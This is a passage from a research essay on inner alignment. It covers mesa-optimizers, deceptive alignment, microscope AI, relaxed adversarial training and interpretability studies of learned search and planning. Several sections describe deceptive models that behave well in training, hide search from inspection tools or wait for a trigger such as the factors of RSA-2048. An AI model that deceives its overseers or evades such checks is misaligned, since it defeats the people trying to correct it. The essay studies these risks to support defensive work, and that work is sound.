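Paul Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* sets out when developers can do without that protection. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour counts, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. The network can then behave badly for a while after each change without the total loss becoming large. Let ρ be the largest loss a single decision can cause, k the number of decisions before retraining takes effect,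 and T the total number of decisions. Christiano's target is a total loss that grows no faster than ρk√T. Leaving aside a constant factor, the average loss per decision is then ρk/√T. If ρk is 1, that is 0.01 after 10,000 decisions and 0.001 after a million.

The argument supports Leike's reduction, but only under strict conditions. Christiano assumes a perfect objective, and the bound is proven for a mathematically convenient class of losses that excludes neural networks. He gives reasons to expect something similar for networks, but is willing to change his mind if experiments show otherwise. Low stakes also require that no AI system can quickly corrupt its own training or take resources out of human control, since a single decision would then do more damage than later retraining could repair. He warns that low stakes don't guarantee safety, because things can also go wrong in thousands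 of tiny steps if people don't understand any of them.

Even if all three requirements hold, a network's goals may not respond to the new training signal. *Outer vs inner misalignment* raises this difficulty. Ngo describes two possibilities for an advanced system that keeps learning while people use it. Its goals may change easily, so that a few corrections end the bad behaviour. Or they may be robust, because changing what a system believes can be much easier than changing what it wants. A system penalised for an action might learn that people tend to catch that sort of action, and keep the goal that led to it. Ngo compares this to humans, who learn quickly from experience but hold on to some goals, such as survival, through a lot of punishment. He doesn't estimate which case is more likely.

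The two-armed learner is too simple to have this problem. It can't detect whether anyone is checking, so a penalty for following s2 can only weaken its use of s2. For a system that can tell when people are checking, Leike's reduction also requires that correction change the goal itself, not only the behaviour under observation. That is a claim about the inner learner, and developers can't establish it by improving the reward function.

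The reduction also covers only what the developers retrain. If the model has trained separate classifiers, as in the forwarding problem, retraining corrects the model but does not change those classifiers.

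## Can the training setup make unwanted inner learners unlikely?

Developers would rather avoid producing an unwanted inner learner than correct one by retraining. Several choices they make before training affect how likely one is to form: the architecture, the model's memory, the computation it can use on each input, and the range of tasks it trains on. In a training story, some of these choices act as constraints and others only as nudges.

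### Limits that developers set in advance

A lookup table can't search, but tables are too weak for most jobs, and Hubinger and colleagues expect inner search to become more likely as an architecture allows a wider range of computations. Memory matters, for example, because a route search has to keep track of which roads it has tried and the best route so far. A network that must answer after a fixed number of steps and then forgets everything has little room for that, while one that carries information from step to step can search for longer. Their 2019 paper described networks that also store information from one episode to the next as completely hypothetical, but language-model agents now do something similar when they save notes to files and read them in later sessions.

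Developers can also narrow the tasks, for instance by building many separate AI services instead of one general system, because fixed rules are often enough for a narrow job. Hubinger and his co-authors suspect that having people in the training environment makes inner learners more likely. To predict what a shopper will do, a network may have to work out how people choose actions to reach a goal, and it could then use the same machinery to choose its own actions. The concern extends to any data that people produced, so developers who train a model on human writing can hardly avoid it.

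Developers could also build a planner into the network, so that learning one would improve its performance less. This replaces an unwanted learner with an intended one, whose objective still comes partly from training.

Some of these measures support a training story better than others. Developers can read the code to confirm that a model keeps nothing after each conversation, which rules out learning across conversations in any version of the model. The claim that a narrow job gives a model little reason to search is a matter of degree, so developers who use it in a rationale need some idea of how narrow is narrow enough.

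### When does search pay?

In a simple model, Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining options, so ten bits pick out one option in 1,024. They hypothesize that any given level of performance takes some minimum number of bits. These can come from training, which selects good rules in advance, or from the trained network, which can search when it meets a situation. Developers usually use far more computation to train a model than to run it, and this favours rules over search.

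Suppose an environment contains N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits to spend. To produce a network that can do x bits of search on the spot, it must spend f(x) of them, and it spreads the rest over all N situations as rules. The search works on whichever situation comes up, so its x bits count in full each time. The optimization behind each situation is then

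(P − f(x))/N + x

and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this largest.

The paper gives no figures, so this example assumes P = 10,000 and f(x) = x², which makes each extra bit of search harder to build than the last.

| Situations (N) | Bits per situation from rules alone | Best amount of search (x) | Bits per situation with that search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 5 | 1,002.5 |
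| 100 | 100 | 50 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

If the network already has x bits of search, adding one more takes about 2x bits of training, each of which could instead have added 1/N of a bit to its performance in each of the N situations. More search therefore helps as long as 2x is less than N. With 10 situations, search adds almost nothing. With 1,000, the best amount would be 500 bits, but training can build only 100, because that uses all 100² bits available and leaves none for rules specific to any situation.

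The same formula shows how much a limit on computation per input lowers the total. Suppose the architecture leaves room for at most 20 bits of search. With 10 situations the limit changes nothing, because training would favor only 5 bits anyway. With 1,000 situations, the total falls from 100 bits to (10,000 − 400)/1,000 + 20 = 29.6. So the limit lowers the total most where search was likely. In the second case the training story may fail the competitiveness test for its goal, since another developer can leave the limit out.

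Hubinger and his co-authors call this a toy model with many questionable simplifications. Real situations overlap. A rule that helps a driver at one junction also helps at thousands of others, so the effective N is smaller than the number of junctions. They also admit that N is vague, because an environment can look varied in its details but uniform in its broad features. The model also assumes that the amount of optimization needed to build a search doesn't depend on N, which is reasonable if a general search routine looks much the same everywhere. The formula contains no objective, so it can help estimate whether a search is likely but not what the search would aim at.

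### Short programs and fast programs

The second argument for learned search in Hubinger and colleagues is compression, which is why a network trained on one long maze might learn a general path-finding routine. Suppose a program must give the next turn on the shortest route between any two of 1,000 towns. A table needs 999,000 entries, one for each ordered pair of towns, while a search needs only a map of perhaps 3,000 roads and a short procedure for comparing routes. A training process that prefers short descriptions will favour the search. If the answers were random, a search would save nothing because there would be no structure to exploit.

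Training can favor simplicity in several ways. Developers may add a penalty on large weights or make different parts of the network share the same weights. Even without a penalty, neural networks are more likely to fit a simple function to their data than a complicated one. A network that is small for its task also has to compress what it learns.

A penalty on running time instead favours the route table, which needs one lookup per question, whereas the search may examine thousands of roads. Hubinger and his co-authors therefore expected that penalizing description length would favour mesa-optimizers and that penalizing computation would disfavour them.

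*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a post on the alignment forums, argues that the compression argument is much weaker for modern deep learning. A network of a given size does roughly the same amount of arithmetic on every input, whatever algorithm its weights encode. It gains little from an algorithm with a short description, and search uses computation that better rules could have used. The post concludes that gradient descent is much less likely to select search than people commonly suppose, but admits that nobody really knows what kinds of program it selects in realistic settings. This objection is good for a network that answers in one pass but weaker for a language model that can reason at length first, because that model can use more computation on harder questions.

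A computation penalty also makes any search that does arise more likely to have the wrong objective, which is why Hubinger and his co-authors call the penalty a double-edged sword. For example, a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Evolution instead gave children a dislike of pain, which takes much less computation. In the same way, a network under pressure to compute less does better with a simple stand-in for the base objective than with the base objective itself.

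The two biases also matter for deception, where a model behaves well in training only because doing so serves some other aim. *Distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, a reader's summary of Hubinger's talk, claims that a simplicity bias favours deceptive models, while a speed bias counts against them because they use more computation. But the summary rejects a speed bias as a remedy, because the resulting models would not perform well enough to compete. These claims are somewhat speculative, as the summary notes.

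### Is the smallest circuit safe?

Paul Christiano asked in *Open question* (2018) whether selecting purely for low computation would be enough to exclude unwanted optimizers, which he called by the older name "daemons", if developers could ignore competitiveness. Specifically, he asked whether the smallest boolean circuit (a fixed arrangement of simple gates) that solves a problem could be a daemon.

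He suspected that it could not. Suppose a circuit meant to predict someone's behaviour contains an agent that predicts well only because good predictors survive. At some point this agent has to work out whether it should predict well, and it always concludes that it should. A circuit that skipped this step would be smaller and just as accurate, and it could never decide to stop predicting well.

The suspicion is hard to prove. The natural method is to show how to build a smaller circuit from any circuit that contains a daemon, but the daemon's workings may be scrambled, as in encryption, and then no efficient procedure can find the part to remove. Christiano thought the question had little practical importance in itself, because almost all realistic training has a strong bias towards simplicity. He hoped that trying to answer it would produce ideas for harder cases.

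One commenter on *Open question* pointed out that the smallest circuit that matches humans at leaving descendants would probably also have stand-in goals, such as food and friends, because working everything out from reproduction takes more computation. It would then keep pursuing them in settings where they no longer help. Christiano agreed, and separated two kinds of daemon. An "upstream" daemon aims at something that leads to good performance, as eating leads to reproduction. A "downstream" daemon aims at something that good performance leads to, such as its own survival, and performs well for that reason. His argument about skipping the question plausibly covers only downstream daemons. He thought upstream daemons were much more likely but easier to handle, because testing in a wider range of situations should expose them, while a downstream daemon looks for a chance to misbehave unnoticed.

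Another commenter gave a trivial counterexample. If the task is to simulate any given computer program, the smallest circuit for that task will simulate an agent whenever the program describes one. Christiano wanted to exclude tasks like this one, which have agents built into them. That is not easy for language models, since people wrote most of the text these models learn to predict.

Hubinger and his co-authors included a version of the conjecture in their June 2019 paper, marked as speculative: the smallest circuit for a problem cannot be a mesa-optimizer. That September, in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019), Hubinger argued that a smallest circuit can still behave deceptively if it does its own learning. He needs two assumptions:

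- There is a set of tasks for which the smallest circuit that averages at least some score B works by learning. For each task, it searches for a good policy and then runs it.
- For at least one task in the set, that search finds a policy that behaves deceptively.

The tasks might be like "label this picture, given these labelled examples". With only a few tasks, the smallest circuit would just store the answers. But stored answers take more space with every task, while a learning procedure stays the same size. If storing answers takes 1,000 gates per task and a learning procedure takes 10 million gates in total, the learning procedure is smaller beyond 10,000 tasks. With 100,000 tasks, storing the answers takes 100 million gates.

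The argument then goes as follows.

1. Join all the tasks into one large task. Its states are the states of all the small tasks, kept separate, and each run starts in one of the small tasks, chosen at random with equal probability.
2. Keep the rules and rewards of each small task as they were, and allow no move from one small task to another.
3. A policy's expected score on the large task is then its average score over the small ones: V\*(π) = (1/n) Σ Vᵢ(π), where n is the number of small tasks.
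4. So a circuit scores at least B on the large task exactly when it averages at least B on the small ones. The smallest circuit that does the first is therefore the smallest that does the second, and by assumption it learns.
5. When a run starts in the task from the second assumption, this circuit finds and runs a deceptive policy. The smallest circuit for the large task is therefore deceptive on some inputs.

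The algebra is sound, so the argument depends on its assumptions. One commenter doubted the first assumption. He argued that if the fastest program has no room for deception, it should have no room for search either. It could instead store good rules and a test for which task it faces. Hubinger answered that for a large enough set of tasks, such as finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function, something like gradient descent would be hard to beat. The commenter conceded that a plain lookup table would do worse, but he still expected the fastest solution to be a combination of very good rules. He thought people use learning because they don't know those rules.

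Another commenter noticed that the proof uses no fact about deception and would work for any property of a policy. The proof shows that a smallest circuit can be deceptive on some task in a set if and only if one can be deceptive on a single task. Hubinger agreed that the result was more general and replied that the detail about learning is there to make the assumptions plausible. He also warned that the example doesn't carry over directly to real machine-learning systems.

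Even as a conditional result, it identifies a gap that a training story could easily have. The developers' size penalty applies to the learning procedure, but the procedure picks its policies by some other standard, perhaps how short they are, so the smallest learner need not choose the smallest policy. This is the forwarding problem again. The heating company's developers would face it if they kept their model small and fast and assumed that its classifiers would inherit whatever safety that provides.

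Hubinger's suggested solution is a training process that leads the models it produces to use the same process themselves, but he left open what that process would be. A later commenter on *Open question* sketched one possibility. Suppose that some penalty on computation does make search safe, and that a model trains a small predictor to forecast something decades away. Nobody can check the forecast for years, so people have to judge it by how the model arrived at it. If they understand why the safe kind of search gives more trustworthy results, they will rate a forecast from such a search more highly, and training will push the model to use it. The commenter thought it totally unclear whether a penalty could work at every level like this, but did not want Hubinger's example to discourage people from trying.

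### An outer loop that undid a limit

The circuit argument concerns a learner below the one the developers trained. A learner added above the trained one can also defeat a safeguard, and there are experiments on this case. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied systems that can change their own future inputs. A news recommender scored on predicting clicks, for example, can raise its score by predicting better or by driving away readers who are hard to predict, though few developers would want it to drive readers away.

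Developers can try to prevent a system from changing its readers to raise its score by making it short-sighted, so that it learns only from the current prediction. Changing the readers would still raise the score, but the system acts as if it wouldn't. Krueger and colleagues call this incentive hidden, and they built very small environments ("unit tests") to find out when it stays hidden.

In one test, a system repeatedly predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂. Both average zero, so the intended prediction is zero for each. But if the system predicts more than 0.5 for y₂, the next y₁ will be exactly zero. If both numbers normally have variance 1, predicting zero for both gives an average squared error of 2 per round. Predicting just above 0.5 for y₂ adds 0.25 to the error on y₂ but removes the error on the next y₁, which brings the total down to about 1.25. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't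 exploit this, because each update compares a prediction only with the number that has just arrived, and on average these updates move a prediction of 0.5 back towards zero.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting gives 0.5 more reward in the current round, whatever happened before. But an agent that always defects gets −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. The researchers trained the agent on its current reward only, so the intended behaviour is to defect. Cooperation is the failure in this test, because it means the agent accepts a lower reward now to improve its future situation.

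Short-sighted agents passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which tunes the settings of a learning algorithm by training a group of learners in parallel. At fixed intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their weights, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. With large groups, the agents often failed, and shorter intervals also made failure more likely.

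The outer loop changed which agents survived, but left the reward formula and the agents' own updates unchanged. After a few rounds, a cooperating agent earns 0 and a defecting agent earns −0.5, so the outer loop copies the cooperator. Each inner learner is still short-sighted, but the process as a whole now selects for agents that invest in their own future.

The researchers ran controls to find out why. When they replaced the outer loop with one that maximized total reward over each interval, agents failed only if the interval was longer than one step, as one would expect if the longer view caused the failures. But agents trained with population-based training failed even when the interval was one step. The researchers' explanation is that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so cooperation and high reward go together.

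Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, can fail in the same way without any outer loop. If an agent usually repeats its previous action, it mostly receives −0.5 when it defects and 0 when it cooperates. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning five times with no weight on future reward, and in three of those runs the agent kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time.

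The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If one cooperator and one defector keep changing places, the cooperator always arrives where the defector has just been and gets −1, while the defector arrives after the cooperator and gets 0.5. Cooperation no longer benefits the agent that cooperates, so the outer loop stops copying cooperators. Context swapping brought failures close to the level without an outer loop in both tests, except that groups of ten with an interval of one step still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

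Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose readers grow more interested in whatever they see and use the service more if they like it. They ran 20 trials with groups of 20 learners. The outer loop made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader. The simulation guaranteed some change, so the evidence is the comparison with training without the outer loop. At equal accuracy, the outer loop caused more change above 60% accuracy and less below it. Context swapping did not work well in this simulation.

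In a training story, "we train the model only on its immediate reward" describes only one loop. The rationale has to cover everything that selects between models, including any automatic tuning. A company that tests twenty versions of a recommender on its customers and keeps the one with the best figures is also running an outer loop, even if a person makes the choice.

### Predicting what training will select

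Developers could run tests like these on their training setup before starting an expensive run. In the recommender, the algorithm that had failed the small tests also caused more change in the readers, so the tests gave a useful warning. However, the remedy that had worked in those tests did not work in the recommender. The tests also detect only one incentive, which researchers had already thought of, in environments simple enough that they could recognize the failure from the agent's behaviour.

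The arguments from simplicity and computation are harder to test, partly because they compare finished programs and leave out how training reaches them. Hubinger and colleagues note that gradient descent moves in small steps, so it can produce a mesa-optimizer only if performance improves more or less steadily along some path to it. A routine for comparing the results of different plans is useless to a network that can't yet predict any results, so training may never build it, even if the complete planner would do very well.

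*Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training* (2025) treats the same limitation as an obstacle to better models. Gradient descent converges to one local minimum, a point where no small change helps, and cannot explore solutions elsewhere. The paper suggests that an ideal learner with unlimited computation would list every model consistent with the data and choose the one favoured by its assumptions about generalization. Claims about the shortest program or the smallest circuit describe that kind of learner. They are weaker evidence about gradient descent, which may stop at a bundle of rules because no path of small improvements leads from there to a search algorithm. The paper calls for training methods that combine broad exploration with the efficiency of gradient descent. If such methods succeed, the path training takes will matter less, and developers will have more reason to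 worry about which program is shortest.

None of this helps developers notice if they were wrong. Suppose their rationale is that the tasks are narrow and the computation per input is limited, so the network will learn rules. If it learns a search instead, and the search scores as well as the rules would have, the loss falls as they hoped. To find the search before it causes trouble, they would have to look inside the network while it trains. Without that, they can only rely on limits that hold regardless of what the network has learned, such as an architecture with no memory between uses.

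## Can inspection show that no unwanted inner learner is there?

Microscope AI is the proposal to learn from a purely predictive model instead of letting it act. The main safeguard in its training story is inspecting the network while it trains.

The specification requires concepts that people can understand and rules out internal optimization. Such a model is desirable because it has no goal and because people can learn from its concepts. The two constraints are that the model must predict well across a large and varied dataset and must pass a check with transparency tools. If the tools find an optimizer, the developers halt training. The nudge is that training tends towards simple solutions, and the developers hope that the simplest good predictor runs no search.

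The specification requires that the model contain no search, but the check establishes only that the tools found none. A search that the tools miss satisfies both constraints, so the simplicity argument is the only reason to doubt that the model contains one.

### Two objections to microscope AI

People plan, so a network that predicts them may have to learn to plan, as in the earlier example of the shopper. For microscope AI, training would then reward what the specification forbids.

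Leela Chess Zero, a chess program, gives this objection some support. Its developers train a network to propose the moves that a separate, hand-written search finds. Researchers have found that the network itself now looks ahead to some extent.

The other objection is that discarding flagged models selects for any model that passes, including one with a search the tools can't see. Suppose that out of 100 training runs, 70 would give a pure predictor, 25 a model with a search the tools can see, and 5 a model with a search they can't. Discarding the 25 leaves 75 models, of which about 7% contain a hidden search. That is much better than the 30% that contained a search before the check. But suppose good prediction nearly always takes a search, so that the numbers are 2, 93 and 5. Then the developers discard 93 models, and 5 of the remaining 7 contain a hidden search. The second objection is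 therefore strongest when the first is correct.

Developers could also use the tools' results as a penalty in training, which is riskier. Gradient descent then changes the model until the tools stop flagging it, either by removing the search or by turning it into something the tools don't recognise. If half of the 25 visible searches in the first example were hidden in this way and the rest were removed, about 17 of the 100 models would contain a hidden search, and all 100 would pass.

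### Judging descriptions of situations

Some searches, or some bad behaviour by a known search, may start only in situations that never come up in training. Developers often look for such cases with adversarial training, in which an adversary tries to find inputs that trigger the behaviour. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives an example where this fails. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes, and nobody has published what they are. A deceptive model could behave well until it sees the two primes in its input, which it can check by multiplying them together. An adversary can't write that input, because it would have to find the primes first.

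Christiano's solution, which Hubinger develops, is to relax the adversary's task so that it only has to describe a situation, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then estimates how likely the situation is to come up in use and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably if it does. The training penalty is the product of these two probabilities, so estimates of 1% and 50% give a penalty of 0.5%.

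The overseer has to get the second estimate from the model's internal workings, since nobody can run the model on a description. Hubinger's overseer is uncertain by default, so parts of the network that it can't interpret count against the model. This makes opaque models fairly easy to flag. The hard condition is that some capable model must be transparent enough to earn a low penalty, and Hubinger thinks the approach has little chance without one.

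If a model searches, the overseer needs to know what the search is for. Hubinger suggests making this manageable by splitting the model into a world model, a search procedure and an objective. The overseer would use tools to confirm that each component is where it should be, then check that the objective is the right one. The other two components would only need to favour no particular goal. This assumes that the most competitive models are optimizers that divide cleanly into these parts, which Hubinger offers only as a conjecture. If they aren't, he would try for a model that represents the world but does no search, which is close to microscope AI.

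### The recursion problem

The overseer in this scheme is a person who can question the model being judged. The person needs the model's help because a powerful model may use knowledge that no person has. But this means the overseer relies on the model's answers even if the model has gone wrong. Hubinger calls this the recursion problem and separates it from the question of whether even an honest overseer could do the job.

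He proposes using an earlier version of the model to inspect the current one. Suppose developers know that a model can't learn to fool its earlier self within 1,000 training steps. Then every 1,000 steps, they use the last approved version to look for faults in the new one. If it finds a fault, they check the version halfway between the two, and keep halving the gap. About ten checks locate the step where the fault appeared. They then resume training from just before that step, with a change that should prevent the fault.

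The scheme only has to work for models that training could reach while the checks are running. But it depends on the figure of 1,000 steps, and it isn't obvious how to measure that. If a model suddenly got much better at deception, the safe interval would shrink without warning. Each approved version is also used to check the next, so a fault that one check misses affects every later check.

### Checking for a precursor

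Developers may be able to rule out an unwanted learner by checking for something it needs. If every such learner must have property Q, a network without Q doesn't contain one. Finding Q doesn't show that an unwanted learner is present, since harmless networks may have Q too. The notes on Hubinger's post mention planning horizon as an example. A model that deceives its developers in training benefits only later, so a model that plans just a few steps ahead may have no reason to do it, and its horizon may be easier to measure than its honesty.

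Hubinger prefers this to looking for deception directly, because a direct check can show only that the model isn't deceptive yet. Once a model is deceptive, it works against the check, and training it to pass may just make it better at hiding. He also cites Rice's theorem, which rules out any general procedure for deciding how an arbitrary program behaves. That reason is the weakest, because a network that runs a fixed number of steps on inputs of limited length is not an arbitrary program, but the practical reasons are enough to support his preference.

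The precursor helps during training only if it appears well before the danger does. Suppose deception becomes possible at a horizon of 100 steps and developers set the limit at 10. A model whose horizon grows from 8 to 15 breaks the limit while it is still harmless, and the penalty can push it back. A model that jumps from 8 to 150 between checks is already capable of deception by the next check. A lower limit leaves more room to correct a model, but it also forbids more models that would have been harmless and useful.

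Memory is an easier precursor to check because developers can read the code to see whether a system stores anything between conversations. But a search that happens entirely within one answer doesn't need that memory, so developers have to look for it in the network's computations.

### Gradient descent inside a Transformer

The most complete identification of an inner learner so far is in very small networks. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) gave Transformers problems that each had a new hidden rule for turning a list of ten numbers, x, into one number, y. The input contained ten examples and a new x, and the network had to predict the matching y.

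Before training anything, the researchers worked out by hand which weights would make one attention layer carry out one step of gradient descent on the examples. The loss to reduce is the squared error

L(W) = (1/2N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

where W is a guess at the rule and N is the number of examples. Take a case with single numbers, where the examples are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and the question is 3. Starting from W = 0 with a step size of 0.4, one step gives W = 2, so the answer is 6. The attention layer gets there without writing W down. It multiplies each example's y by its x and by the new x, adds up the results and scales them: (0.4/2) × (2×1×3 + 4×2×3) = 6.

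They then trained a layer in the ordinary way and compared it with the one they had built. The two layers' predictions agreed almost perfectly on 10,000 new problems. Their weights also agreed almost perfectly after a correction for scale, and a layer with the average of the two sets of weights did as well as either. When the inputs were larger than in training, both layers got worse in the same way.

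This study identified both a learning process and its objective, though one layer on its own leaves some doubt about the objective. Linear attention also fits the objective that Nested Learning assigns to it, here −⟨Wx, y⟩, because the first gradient step from W = 0 is the same as for squared error. Later steps differ. With a step size of 0.2, gradient descent on squared error takes W to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, approaching 2, while the other objective takes it to 1, 2 and 3. The trained networks with several layers matched an improved version of gradient descent on squared error, in which each layer works on the error left by the previous layers. So even when the learning process is known exactly, finding its objective can take a further test.

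In that study, the training explicitly rewarded learning from examples. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues trained networks only to predict the next item in a sequence, as language models do. A new simple rule generated each sequence, so memorising one rule would not help. The early layers learned to join each item to the one before it, which turned the sequence into a set of worked examples. The later layers reduced the squared error on those examples step by step. For networks with a simplified form of attention, an expression with 16 numbers could replace the 3,200 weights in each attention head with almost no loss.

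Here too the researchers found both the process and the objective. They also tested the trained networks on a kind of data the learner wasn't made for, a list of separate problems, each an input followed by its answer. The networks treated each answer and the next problem's input as a pair too, which adds n − 1 false pairs to n examples. Their predictions got worse with the first few extra examples and improved only later. A training story that gave the objective as "minimize squared error on the examples" would have been correct but wouldn't have predicted this, because it left out which pairs the network treats as examples.

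### Does the finding extend to language models?

Theory suggests that the result depends on the training data. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a one-layer linear Transformer ends up doing one step of gradient descent if the data meet a certain condition, and generally won't do ordinary gradient descent otherwise.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared LLaMa-7B, a real language model, given a few examples in its prompt with a copy trained by gradient descent on the same examples. Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order, but the prompted model's answers changed with the order of the examples, and changed more than under versions of gradient descent that take examples one at a time. The prompted model was also usually more accurate. In sorting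 news stories by topic, the copy trained on 8 examples was right 42% of the time, and it needed 512 examples to reach 69%.

They also compared each model's ten most likely next words. The prompted model and the trained copy shared few of them. But copies trained by gradient descent with different settings also shared few with each other, so this comparison is weak evidence about the mechanism.

A language model could still be running gradient descent on some small part of itself. Shen and colleagues tested only two likely parts, because there are far too many to test them all. Their results make a strong claim of equivalence very doubtful but don't exclude a narrower one. *Learning without training* (2025) still described the gradient-descent account as a "prominent hypothesis".

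Researchers dispute what the learner is doing even in small networks. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites work by Hill and colleagues on Transformers trained for the same kind of regression problem. These failed when the prompts came from a different distribution, in a way that pointed to memorised features of the training data. This is good evidence that the networks were not solving the least-squares problem exactly, since the shift would not affect an exact method. It is weaker evidence against gradient descent with a fixed number of steps, because in the 2022 experiments real gradient descent also failed on larger inputs, as its step size suited the training range.

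### Plans in Sokoban and chess

Researchers have also found searches that choose actions, which are closer to what the 2019 paper on learned optimization described. Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Guez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a network called DRC to play Sokoban, with no planner built in. They argued that the network planned, partly because it did better with extra time. According to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), showing the network the first position ten times before it moved raised the share of levels it solved by 4.7%.

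Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a plan inside the network that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead, and showed that the plan causes those actions. They also noticed that the network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute, and that training rewards this.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read planning concepts from the network's internal activity. They watched plans form, then altered the plans and found that the network's behaviour changed accordingly. The algorithm resembled a search that works forwards and backwards at once. The plans appeared in training at about the same time as the ability to use extra thinking time.

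Given that timing, one easy precursor check is to give the network more time and see whether it improves. But this would miss a planner that already finishes within its normal time, and some networks have no way to use extra time. Leela's network produces its move in a single pass of fixed length, yet Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, showed that it looks ahead in certain positions. The squares where later moves will land have an unusually large effect on the network's choice of its current move, and particular attention heads carry information from those squares back to the current move's square. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, traced this up to seven moves ahead and found signs that the network considers several lines of play, though the extent varies strongly with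 the position.

These studies located a process that represents where boxes and pieces will go, but they don't show what makes the network prefer one plan to another. In Sokoban the reward is for getting boxes onto marked squares, but we can't infer the network's preference from that, and the same inference fails in the maze with red doors. If every target in training has the same marking, a plan to push a box there fits both "cover the targets" and "cover squares that look like this", and reading the route from the network's activity doesn't distinguish them. The researchers would have to put the marking somewhere else and see where the plan goes.

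What developers need to find depends on the training story. The Microscope AI story rules out all internal search, so finding a search process is enough reason to halt training. If a story allows a planner, it has to specify the planner's objective, so developers need to identify that objective as well.

They also need to know whether the search decides what the network does. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studied chess puzzles whose solutions Leela's network "forgets", to find out whether the look-ahead had failed or been overruled. It concludes that learned priors, preferences the network acquired in training, override the look-ahead. A specification that described the search perfectly would therefore mispredict those moves.

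Bush and colleagues consider their work important partly because language models trained by reinforcement learning now show planning too. Finding plans in those models is harder. In Sokoban, researchers know in advance that a plan must be a route for a box, so they know what to train their probes on. A language model's plan to win over a reluctant customer has no standard form, and a probe for the wrong form would find nothing.

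### How much a clean result is worth

A failed search for a learner inside a model can be weak evidence that none is there. LLaMa-7B plainly learns from the examples in its prompt, since its answers improve with them, but Shen and colleagues looked for one particular mechanism for this learning and didn't find it. If the learning had not been visible in the model's answers, someone might have taken the same result as a sign that the model contained no learner.

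A negative result also covers only the inputs researchers tried. To study look-ahead in Leela, researchers used 23,601 puzzle positions that the network solved. Each had a single best line of play and was hard to judge without considering future moves. An inspector who didn't already suspect look-ahead might have picked quiet positions and seen very little of it.

The value of a clean result depends on how often the inspection finds a learner when one is present. Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that their network contains an unwanted learner, and their tools never raise a false alarm. If the tools catch half of all such learners, a clean result lowers the chance to 11%. If they catch 95%, it falls to about 1.2%. Without an estimate of the detection rate, developers can't tell how much a clean result should lower the chance.

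Developers could estimate how often inspection detects inner learners by planting some. One team would prepare a set of networks, some with an inner learner and some without, and a second team would try to identify which have one. Catching all of twenty planted learners would be encouraging, but a method that catches only 86% of learners would still do so about 5% of the time.

The planted learners would also have to resemble those that training produces. The construction by von Oswald and colleagues could be planted almost as it is, but it would make the test too easy. Shen and colleagues calculated that, at LLaMa's size, the construction would need more than 99.99% of the entries in some of its weight matrices to be zero, and LLaMa's own weights are nowhere near that sparse. An inspector could find the planted learner just by looking for the zeros. Learners that the first team obtained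 by training would be a fairer test, especially if it had also trained some of them to evade the inspectors' tools.

If a training story allows for a search, the second team should also have to name the search's objective. The first team could train pairs of networks that behave identically on ordinary levels but have different aims, for example by rewarding one for covering targets and the other for covering a certain colour. The second team would see only the networks and the ordinary levels, and would have to say which network had which aim. Someone guessing would get all of ten pairs right about once in a thousand attempts.

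## Do the stories told for today's language models cover what the models learn later?

Developers of language-model assistants don't publish training stories under that name, but they publish most of the parts. They describe the model they want, explain what the stages of training are for, and have begun to test whether a stage does what they hoped. Nearly all of this concerns the model as it is when training ends.

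### Four kinds of training

People couldn't agree on GPT-3's base objective even though it went through only one kind of training. Current assistants go through several kinds, each with its own data and measure of success.

| Stage | What the model trains on | What developers want from it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A vast amount of internet text, which the model learns to predict | Language, knowledge and general expectations about the world |
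| Midtraining | A smaller set of chosen documents, sometimes ones that another model wrote | Expectations that steer what the model takes from later training |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example conversations in which an assistant behaves as intended | The manner and conduct of the assistant |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks with a score, such as maths and programming problems that a program can check | Skill at reasoning and at carrying out tasks |

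Each training stage starts from the previous stage's weights. Pretraining rewards accurate prediction of whatever people wrote, fine-tuning rewards imitation of a chosen character, and reinforcement learning rewards results. None of these objectives alone describes the finished model, so the description has to come from the developers' own account of what they want.

### A character for the whole model

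Two such accounts are OpenAI's Model Spec and the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its assistant Claude. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trace some of their differences to two ideas about how to align a model: give it clear rules, or cultivate judgement and values that it can apply in context.

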